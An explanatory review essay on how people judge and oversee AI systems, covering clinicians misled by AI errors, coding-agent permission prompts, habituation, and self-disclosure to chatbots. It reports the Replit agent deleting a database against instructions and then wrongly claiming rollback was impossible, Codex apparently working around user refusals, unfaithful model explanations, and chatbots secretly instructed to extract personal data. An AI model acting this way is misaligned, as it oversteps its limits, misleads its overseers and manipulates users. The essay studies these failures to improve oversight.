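With only 48 people, this estimate is very imprecise. A 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figure, runs from about 0.1 (negligible) to about 1.25 (very large). The researchers' pilot study also found the opposite. Among its eight participants, 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned how the assistant worked contained mistakes, compared with 22% for the others. In the main experiment, the figures were 23% and 15%. Eight people are too few to draw firm conclusions from, but the reversal is a reason not to put too much weight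 on either result.

The researchers had planned to compare the mistakes in the finished letters. They also did an exploratory analysis of the flawed suggestions people accepted, to understand why the letters had turned out as they did. People who had learned how the assistant worked accepted more flawed suggestions per word (p = 0.015), but the difference in the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.084). The researchers did not correct for running several tests, which makes it more likely that one of them looks significant by chance.

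Native language also complicates the comparison, because 16 of the 24 people who watched the shorter video were native English speakers, but only 10 of the 24 who watched the longer one were. When the researchers adjusted for this, the evidence on flawed suggestions per word weakened (p = 0.073). They did not report the same adjustment for mistakes in the finished letters, where native language may matter more because participants wrote about 60% of the text themselves.

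Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest that learning how the assistant worked made people trust it too much. If so, they may have accepted more flawed suggestions because, like the reviewer after her course, they could still spot errors but objected less. They also found the assistant easier to use (4.4 against 3.9 out of 5), but the difference was not significant by the stricter standard the researchers set for their survey.

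Overconfidence does not fit all the other findings, though, and the survey had no question about trust. The better-taught group didn't ask for significantly more suggestions, accept a significantly larger share of them or edit them less. Both groups mostly disagreed that the suggestions were free of errors, with averages of 2.1 and 1.7 out of 5. Both also avoided many of the flawed suggestions, which made up 40% of those on offer but a smaller share of those accepted than if people had chosen at random.

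Another possible explanation is that the longer video tired people. Five of the 24 who watched it failed a quiz question about whether the assistant used AI, which everyone in the other group got right. The researchers think these five misread the question, and that the length of the video may have contributed. People may also have heard that the software filters its suggestions and assumed that it removes mistakes, when it actually removed duplicates and blocked content. Rismani and colleagues propose that people may have paid more attention to the content of the suggestions than to their spelling.

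The video could hardly have helped participants find the mistakes, because the mistakes did not arise from the process it described. The researchers had added them separately by instructing a language model to rewrite some of the suggestions badly. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that general knowledge about an AI does not make people more vigilant, but weak evidence against teaching them about the AI's particular failures.

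### Physicians and planted errors

Study participants might reasonably tolerate a misspelling in a letter that nobody will send. Diagnosis is a more serious test. In several recent studies, researchers gave clinicians wrong advice, using either errors they had created or an AI's own mistakes, to see who would follow it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

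Those physicians averaged 73% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors did no harm on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones must have been about twice as large. Those physicians also scored lower on their first choice of diagnosis, at 76% compared with 91%.

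AI errors still misled physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI critically. We can't tell from the trial whether the course helped, because all the physicians took it. We also don't know whether they would have done better without AI. And because the trial scored the physicians' reasoning, we don't know how often they rejected good advice, so we can't separate their ability to spot errors from their willingness to object.

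The trial reported in *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar et al., 2025) was not designed to measure what the physicians believed about ChatGPT either. Its two registered outcomes were both diagnostic scores. A physician who followed a bad recommendation may have thought ChatGPT almost infallible, or distrusted it but had no better idea.

Knowing medicine may protect people more than knowing about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they thought was a new AI product. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also did worse with wrong suggestions, dropping from 82% to 46%, but they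 resisted them more often, presumably because they could read the mammograms better themselves.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an online study in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians each accepted or rejected an AI's advice on 21 fictional patients. They rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1, well below the imaginary reviewer's 1.8.

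Participants were also reluctant to object. The scoring penalised both kinds of mistake equally, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were wrong, so they had no good reason to favour acceptance. With the same ability to tell good advice from bad but no bias towards accepting it, they would have rejected about 69% of the wrong recommendations and 31% of the correct ones. This would have raised the share of right decisions only from 66% to about 69%. Their main difficulty was therefore telling good advice from bad, and their reluctance mostly affected which mistakes they made. These calculations are rough because they pool people who may have had different thresholds for objecting, and Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

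Participants had some doubts about the wrong recommendations, trusting them about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of them.

### Citations and reasons

One way to help people judge an AI's answers is to teach them about the AI in general. Another is to show them the grounds for each answer so that they can check it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did this with CORA, an AI that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical sources. They relied on the errors CORA made by itself rather than planting any. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. For each question, they gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

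CORA raised physicians' overall accuracy from 71% to 83%. The danger came from wrong answers that appeared to have a source. The table shows how often physicians kept their own answer when either they or CORA, but not both, had initially been right.

| Physician's view of CORA's sources | CORA wrong, physician right | CORA right, physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported its answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 23% (28 of 121) |
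| None supported its answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 66% (33 of 50) |

Physicians were right to keep their own answer in the middle column but wrong to do so in the last. When a source seemed to support CORA's answer, they gave way much more readily, whether or not the answer was right. They seem largely to have been less willing to object, although the numbers are small and the two columns compare physicians on different questions.

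Relying on the sources was reasonable up to a point. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But a physician who relies on the sources can't tell from them alone when they are misleading. We also can't be sure that the sources changed anyone's mind. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, even though Chanda and colleagues reminded them to judge the sources separately.

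An AI can also set out its reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases. Some worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

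Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their other figures don't fit this very well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30% of the time if they saw its reasoning and 31% of the time if they saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), so part of the benefit may have come from better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, showing the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

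The list of five diagnoses did worse than either. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their answer 63% of the time if the accompanying explanation was correct, and 80% of the time if it was not. Physicians often use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early, but here the list did not protect them. However, the AI made different mistakes in different formats, so some lists may have contained more tempting errors.

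### Did anyone ask what they believed?

These studies contain very little evidence about what clinicians thought the AI was, although they contain a lot about what clinicians did. Choudhury and colleagues came closest to asking directly. They asked about general trust in AI, how transparent its recommendations seemed and whether participants wanted to use it at work, but not how participants thought it worked or where they expected it to fail. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether particular sources supported particular answers. Physicians' beliefs about an answer may differ from their beliefs about the system.

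The same gap appears in a larger set of studies. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Eleven had measured attitudes beforehand, such as trust in AI or confidence in one's own judgement, but none tested whether those attitudes affected how well clinicians performed with the AI. The review found one study in which knowledge of AI made no difference to performance and another in which it made performance worse. These results are consistent with the cover letter experiment, but two studies are limited evidence.

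None of these results can therefore be traced to an inconsistent mental model. A radiologist who accepts one wrong suggestion and rejects the next may have switched between two mental models of the AI, or may have found the second mistake easier to see. Choudhury and colleagues measured each person's trust 21 times and found that people who trusted one recommendation tended to trust the next. But they asked about each recommendation, and the advice kept changing between right and wrong.

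To find out whether understanding helps, researchers would need to teach randomly chosen people about an AI's actual weaknesses, ask what they believe about it, and record how they respond to both its errors and its correct answers. The studies described here each do some of these things.

### Asking an AI about its own mistake

When something goes wrong, many people first ask the AI what happened, but its explanation may also be wrong. Asking is sensible with a colleague, who was there and usually knows something about why they acted.

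In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, even though he had told it not to change anything without his permission. When Lemkin asked about it, the agent acknowledged the deletion and said it had "panicked". It also said rolling back to an earlier version could not restore the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

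The agent's statements varied widely in reliability. It could report the deletion correctly because the commands it had run were probably in the text it was working from. But a language model can't work out by examining itself whether Replit could restore the data, because that depends on the company's systems. It needs documentation or a test, and without them it may still answer confidently. The remark about panic resembles what a person might say after such a mistake, and it is not evidence that anything like panic caused the deletion.

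Even a model's own account of its reasoning may be wrong. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong. Their explanations gave plausible reasons for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why people can't assume that a reasonable explanation describes what produced an answer.

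An explanation helps a reviewer spot errors only if it tends to look different when the AI is wrong. If it is equally fluent either way, it may even make her less willing to object. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost the data, because he would have had no reason to try the rollback. The same caution applies to an agent's description of an action it wants permission to take.

Knowing how a language model works should help here, although it could not help with the planted spelling mistakes. Someone who understands that the model writes its account of a failure the same way it writes everything else can predict where that account is likely to go wrong. They will check the log to see what the agent did and test whether the backup works.

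## When do people stop or overrule an AI that acts for them?

Jason Lemkin told the Replit agent to ask before changing anything, but evidently nothing in the software enforced this, and the agent deleted his database. Many agents now have a stronger safeguard, in which the program running the agent pauses before a risky step until the user approves or refuses it. Users of one popular coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Many of these approvals are sensible because most requests are harmless, but in experiments people have also approved dangerous commands and actions they had earlier said they never wanted. Contradictory beliefs about the agent could explain this, but there is better evidence for habit or a reasonable decision to supervise in a different way.

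### How a permission request works

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. An agent can rename a folder of photographs itself instead of telling someone how to do it, as a chatbot would. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in a loop. The language model proposes an action, the program around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one.

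A permission request interrupts this loop. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or approve it and opt out of future requests for such commands. Users can also write rules that allow some commands in advance, or turn off all requests.

Permission requests often give users little information to base a decision on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed permission systems and found that most requests in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so users learn little from reading the command carefully.

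The same paper analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and the user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request for approval was uninformative. People write such reports after something has gone wrong, so the figures don't measure how often approval fails, but they do show that some users had no real chance to object.

### How often people refuse

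The 97% figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company reported it in support of a new default setting that replaces most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported 93%.

We can infer little about users' attention from a high approval rate. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who reads every request and never makes a mistake will approve 99.9% of them. To find out whether users are reading the requests, we need to know what they do when one is dangerous.

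Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request from an AI acting for them. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

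The low overall figure is hard to dismiss, though the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The decline is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Testers who approve requests without reading them may reach the fiftieth sooner than careful testers do. Anthropic's article doesn't include whether the command's timing was randomized. If it wasn't, part of the decline may reflect differences between testers rather than a change over time.

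The article also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't separate their ability to spot danger from their willingness to object. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session, roughly as Claude Code's users do. If that share later fell to 0.5%, growing reluctance to object could explain the whole decline in catches, with no loss of ability (d′ would be about 0.9 throughout). If it stayed at 3%, the testers would have almost lost the ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

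Claude Code's users are much more willing to object to plans. The agent can set out what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. Because a plan is written in ordinary language, users can compare it with what they wanted, and rejecting it may only be a way of asking for a better one. A single command is a fragment of a longer job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising an agent requires a suitable mental model of a large and varied stream of information, and such a model is difficult to build from isolated commands. The rejections therefore don't necessarily show that users think the agent makes mistakes when planning but not when carrying out the work, which would be an odd belief, since the same model does both.

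The 97% also excludes requests that users have chosen not to receive. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (text instructions to the computer) to run without a request. Sixty-two per cent had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests turned off. Some of these users had presumably considered the risk and accepted it, while others may just have wanted the requests to stop.

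### Saying "ask me" and then saying yes

Most people who will use agents for email and shopping are not programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through one scripted day, in which it tidied an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and handled the travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for these tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

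One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions an AI model had flagged, which included all seven extra actions. The third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each of these, they could let the assistant act, have it ask first, or forbid the action.

The third group chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they usually said yes when the assistant asked about an extra action. They may therefore not have had more control than the other groups.

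| How people gave permission | Number of people | Average requests per person | Extra actions approved when asked | Extra actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| Approved what a model flagged | 44 | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| Set their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

The approval rates are not quite comparable, because people who had forbidden something never received a request about it, which removed some likely refusals from the third group. But this can't explain the whole difference. The group's rules settled 46 of the 245 extra actions without a request being sent. Even if people had refused all 46, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%.

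Yan could not tell why the people who wrote rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the risk. Some of them were also not randomly assigned to the group, because Yan recruited them later to make up the numbers, but the difference was similar among the people who were randomly assigned. An extra action is also not necessarily harmful. The assistant asked 31 people in this group about calling the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them said yes. Few users would call that a failure of oversight.

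Private messages are more worrying. Among people who received a request to let the assistant read them, 17 of 23 in the rules group agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that had to approve each action.

Unlike most of the studies of chatbot beliefs, Yan also collected two answers from the same person about nearly the same thing. Before the simulated day began, participants said whether an assistant should do things like reading their messages to fill in some details. In 56 cases in the rules group, someone who had answered "never" later received a request for the matching action. They approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one.

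These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because the early question was whether the assistant should read the messages "on its own", and a person can object to that but agree when the assistant asks. This explanation is weakened by the fact that "ask me first" was one of the options and these people had not chosen it. They may have changed their minds once they had a trip to organise. Even so, both answers concern what they wanted the assistant to do, which can change while their beliefs about what the assistant is and how reliable it is stay the same.

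Participants felt similarly in control whichever system they used, even though more of the extra actions went through for people who had their own rules.

### What developers can see of an agent's work

Professional programmers know more about what a command does, but they also have trouble following an agent. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents and then surveyed 115 others. The interviewees understood an agent mainly through its output, such as changed files, logs and its running account of its reasoning. They were less sure how it decided what to do, when it would ask for permission and what happened to their data. One said it was impossible to see what a main agent's helpers were doing when several worked at once.

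In the survey, 73% said that they fully understood what their agents did, and 63% said that they sometimes doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 41 of the 115 people said both. The two answers are compatible, because someone who understands agents well has good reason to doubt their reports, as Lemkin's experience with Replit shows. Still, this may be the clearest case in the study of one person giving two answers that seem to conflict. One interviewee trusted the tool but added that this "doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

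Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all so similar that they "stopped caring".

They were more careful with some requests than with others. Seventy-seven per cent looked more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain greater control of the computer, and 64% at requests they did not expect. Besides reviewing requests, 69% stepped in while the agent was working, 52% checked the finished result, and half set limits beforehand. Another study of developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), also found that much of their oversight consists of things other than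 approving the agent's requests, and that some of it, like revising a plan with the agent, comes before the agent starts.

These are volunteers describing their own habits, and people may overstate how carefully they read. Their accounts still show that a refusal can achieve less than the user expects, because it overrides one action and may leave the agent pursuing the same plan. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route was consistent with the refusals.

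Approvals can also cover more than the user has in mind. Another interviewee asked an agent to change one project and gave it access to a whole workspace, and the agent changed other projects too. The agent had not broken any rule, but the interviewee had been thinking only about the one task when approving access to the workspace.

### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's February study of Claude Code found that experienced users let the agent run without any manual approval more often than newer users did, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions people did so in more than 40%. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. If people grew careless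 with practice, we might expect them to interrupt the agent less often.

These findings are compatible because people can trust an agent to act without approval and still supervise it. A driving instructor, for example, doesn't approve each turn of the wheel but stays ready to brake. Anthropic interprets its figures in roughly this way, suggesting that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it needs redirecting.

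The study mentions two other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Some newcomers may have wanted fewer approval requests from the start but not known how to change the settings, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. A third possibility is that the people who reach 750 sessions always differed from those who gave up after 20.

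Users may interrupt an agent more often without objecting more overall. Those who approve each step can object by refusing a request, but they lose that option when they turn approval requests off. If each turn contained five requests and the user had a 3% chance of refusing each one, about 14% of turns would include a refusal. Interruptions rose by only four percentage points, though that is an average over all users, many of whom still approved actions by hand. We can't tell from these figures whether experienced users stop the agent more or less often in total.

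Users interrupt AI agents for many reasons other than catching mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 7%, the user had already received enough help. A low rate of intervention can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

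### Do people contradict themselves, or stop noticing?

A person has contradictory beliefs about an agent if, for example, they believe it makes dangerous mistakes when they are planning their work, but believe it doesn't when an approval request appears. None of these studies asked people what they believed about the agent at the moment they approved something. The apparent contradictions in Yan's and Salerno's results and the gap between plans and commands have other explanations.

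Some people also knowingly approve things carelessly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its work without proper checks. One admitted doing this knowingly and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. That person held consistent beliefs but did not act on them. Another said they might not even notice doing it when busy.

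Habituation is the tendency to respond less and less to something that keeps recurring, as when people stop hearing a ticking clock. It explains this without assuming that their beliefs changed. A permission request looks much the same every time and nearly always turns out to be harmless, so people easily start to ignore it. The decline in Anthropic's test fits this explanation, as do developers' reports that they had stopped paying attention.

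The best evidence that individuals change over time comes from people who review AI-written code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Approvals rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

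Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, because a reviewer who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during the study, so their code may have improved. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality over time, and without that measure we can't tell whether reviewers had become habituated or were responding to better code.

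Habituation doesn't explain Yan's results very well. The people who received the most requests approved the smallest share of the extra actions. People in the group that set its own rules spent an average of nine seconds on each request, long enough to read a one-line description. But eighteen requests may be too few for habituation to set in, and a programmer may see hundreds in a day. The results suggest that people can approve things they might regret even when they are paying attention.

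### When is it sensible to stop approving each step?

Reading every request an agent makes is not always worth the time. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to check a request, one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a user who checks will spot half of the dangerous ones. On average, the user spends 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours, to prevent one accident. If the worst the agent can do is spoil an afternoon's work that a backup will restore, the user should skip the requests and check the result. Spending 56 hours on checks is worthwhile if the agent can delete a company's customer records.

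Many developers seem to reason like this. In Salerno's survey, 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where the agent can't reach anything important, and 70% supervised more closely when a task was important or risky. In Anthropic's sample of actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so watching the agent and correcting it afterwards could work for most actions. For the rest, which might include sending an email to a customer, the user has to object beforehand.

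Monitoring also requires noticing that something has gone wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes made an error that passed every check the user could see. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the hidden errors, even when highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the error but misread it. They were wrong about how well they had checked, which is different from holding contradictory beliefs about the agent.

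A user who has moved from approving actions to monitoring them may therefore readily interrupt an agent that is obviously stuck but fail to stop one whose damage is hard to notice. Anthropic's figures can't establish whether this happens, because they include the interruptions people made but not the ones they should have made. The February study's conclusion that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight is fair, but the figures don't rule out that they are.

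The existing studies did not record everything researchers would need to tell the three explanations apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts, based on its definition. Nobody has yet tested these predictions together.

| What researchers could record | Contradictory beliefs | Habituation | Sensible move to monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a user believes about the agent, both when planning a task and when approving a command | The answers conflict | The answers agree | The answers agree, or change after new evidence |
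| Dangerous commands caught after the request changes its appearance | No lasting pattern | More, for a while | About as many as before |
| Where users stop reading requests | Wherever the more trusting belief comes to mind | After many similar requests, even risky ones | Where the agent has a good record or mistakes are easy to undo |
| Harmful actions stopped by any means, including interruptions and later checks | Depends on the situation | Fewer | As many as before, or more |

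The last row matters most for safety and is the hardest to fill in, because researchers need to know about the harmful actions that nobody noticed. They could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in ordinary work, with the users' consent, and count how many people stop the imitations at any stage. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. Each person would need to see several imitations at random times over weeks or months, so that researchers could distinguish a change in one person from a difference between people.

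Such a study should also vary what the request tells the user. If people catch many more dangerous commands when the request includes the warning "this will delete 4,000 customer records", they may have approved earlier ones mainly because they didn't understand them, rather than out of habit or belief. The study should also cover different kinds of agent, because programmers probably have few qualms about stopping a coding tool, whereas someone attached to a companion chatbot may hesitate for emotional reasons.

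## Why do people tell an AI things they want kept private?

People tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and affairs that they would hide from a colleague. The belief that a chatbot is only a program, so nobody is there to judge them, can encourage this. So can the belief that a sympathetic listener is there, because the chatbot answers like one. These beliefs seem to conflict, although a user could think of a chatbot as both kind in manner and incapable of disapproval. Whether a secret stays private depends on who can read the conversation afterwards, and neither belief is about that.

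### Nobody there to judge

In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested the first belief in 2014 with a virtual interviewer, an animated figure on a screen that asked people questions such as how well they slept. They told some participants that a computer program controlled the interviewer, and others that a colleague in another room was operating it and could see and hear them. They also varied who was really in control, so some people who thought they were dealing with a computer had a human operator watching them.

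Participants who believed a computer was operating the interviewer reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a person was (16.5 points against 18.6 on a questionnaire), and they made less effort to look good. Neither result depended on whether a person was actually operating it. One participant who knew people were listening said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

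The paper reports a difference in fear of 0.75 standard deviations, which would be large, but its averages and test statistic imply about 0.4. The researchers also excluded 85 of the 239 people they recruited, most of them apparently for answering incorrectly when asked who controlled the interviewer. Excluding people for this reason can leave two groups that differ in other ways. People who feel less afraid also don't necessarily reveal more, though the team's journal paper, *It's only a computer* (2014), reports that observers rated people as more willing to disclose when they believed a computer controlled the interviewer.

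Gratch and colleagues also describe an older survey method in which people write their answers on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know somebody will read the sheet later. Confiding in a chatbot may work similarly. A user can believe both "nobody is watching me now" and "someone may read this later" without contradiction, but can easily go from the first belief to thinking "nobody will ever read this".

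Users of newer systems describe the same relief. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of AI health coaching, people used the system's diary to describe anxiety, overwork and the death of a relative. One felt comfortable doing so because the system was "not an actual person". In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people interviewed by an AI said they felt freer because nobody was observing them, though some participants gave shallower answers without a human listener. *MimiTalk* (2025) reports franker answers in AI-led interviews on sensitive topics such as academic integrity.

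### A sympathetic listener

In an experiment published in 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner found that people disclosed as much to a supposed chatbot as to a person, which suggests that the absence of a judge is not all that matters. Ho describes the experiment in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. Participants talked about either their feelings or their schedule for the day. Every partner was human, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot. People felt better and more understood after discussing their feelings, and the benefit was as large with a supposed chatbot as with a person.

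Ho explains the result by arguing that we instinctively respond to a computer as we would to a person, but that theory failed when Heyselaar later tested it with desktop computers. The result could also arise if people feared a chatbot's judgement less but expected less understanding from it, and the two effects cancelled out. Either way, the result shows only how people respond to being told that their partner is a chatbot, because the partners were humans who gave better replies than chatbots of the time could.

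More recent experiments have found that people sometimes hold back when talking to a machine. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a research assistant called Sam. People wrote more to Sam, although most suspected that both were chatbots. But their answers to D12 were more emotional, so a longer answer is not necessarily more intimate.

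*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. People were less willing to confide in a chatbot than in a doctor in the same room (averages of 3.9 and 4.8). The average for a doctor typing online was 4.2, and the difference between that and the chatbot's average could be due to chance. But many people in the online group seem to have doubted that the doctor was human, since on average they rated their agreement that they had chatted with a machine at 5.1 out of 7. A real patient also has a reason to tell a doctor more, because the doctor can treat them.

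A chatbot's behavior may matter more than its label. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to an ordinary chatbot or to one with secret instructions to collect personal data. Some of the chatbots collecting data were told simply to ask for it, some to help with the user's request first, and some to build rapport by being sympathetic.

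All three kinds collected more information than the ordinary chatbot, which rarely asked for any. The first two collected the most, but people thought them riskier and gave them more false answers. People told the sympathetic kind less than they told the first two, but they trusted it as much as the ordinary chatbot and lied to it about as rarely. The researchers checked participants' answers against existing records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of the first two kinds and only 4 to the sympathetic kind.

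These people noticed when a chatbot asked for too much or asked irrelevant questions, and they protected themselves by lying. A sympathetic chatbot can ask the same questions without seeming intrusive. The experiment varied the chatbot's manner but did not measure whether people thought it cared about them, so belief in a sympathetic listener is only one possible explanation. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports that studies of chatbots that confide in their users have had mixed results.

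A chatbot's description of its own memory can also affect how comfortable people feel. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 people talk to a chatbot on two days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness. The chatbot described itself to half of them as a stranger who would not remember the conversation, and to the rest as a companion who would.

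When loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable confiding in the stranger than in the companion (5.9 against 5.2 out of 7). When hobbies came first, this difference disappeared, and people enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more with the companion. The two groups did not differ significantly in how honest they said they were or how much they wrote.

The researchers logged every message to the "stranger" anyway, to fix technical problems and count words, but did not read the messages. As with the hidden operators in 2014, people's comfort depended on what the researchers had led them to believe, so they could not judge from it what was happening to their words.

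### Where a message goes

Suppose a woman types "I've found a lump and I haven't told my husband" into ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's 2025 policies for personal accounts, the company stores the message and the reply until she deletes them, then normally removes them from its systems within 30 days. It also keeps a "temporary chat", which never appears in her history, for up to 30 days.

Automated systems check conversations for misuse and danger, and OpenAI's staff or contractors may read some of them. In August 2025, the company said it might contact the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Her message is unlikely to lead to that, but she can't tell whether anyone has read it.

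OpenAI may also use the message to train later models, unless she has turned this off in the settings. Training adjusts the numbers from which the model calculates its answers, rather than storing her sentence for the model to look up. But models do memorise some of their training text, and researchers have extracted names and contact details with specially written prompts. The risk is probably small for a sentence that appears only once.

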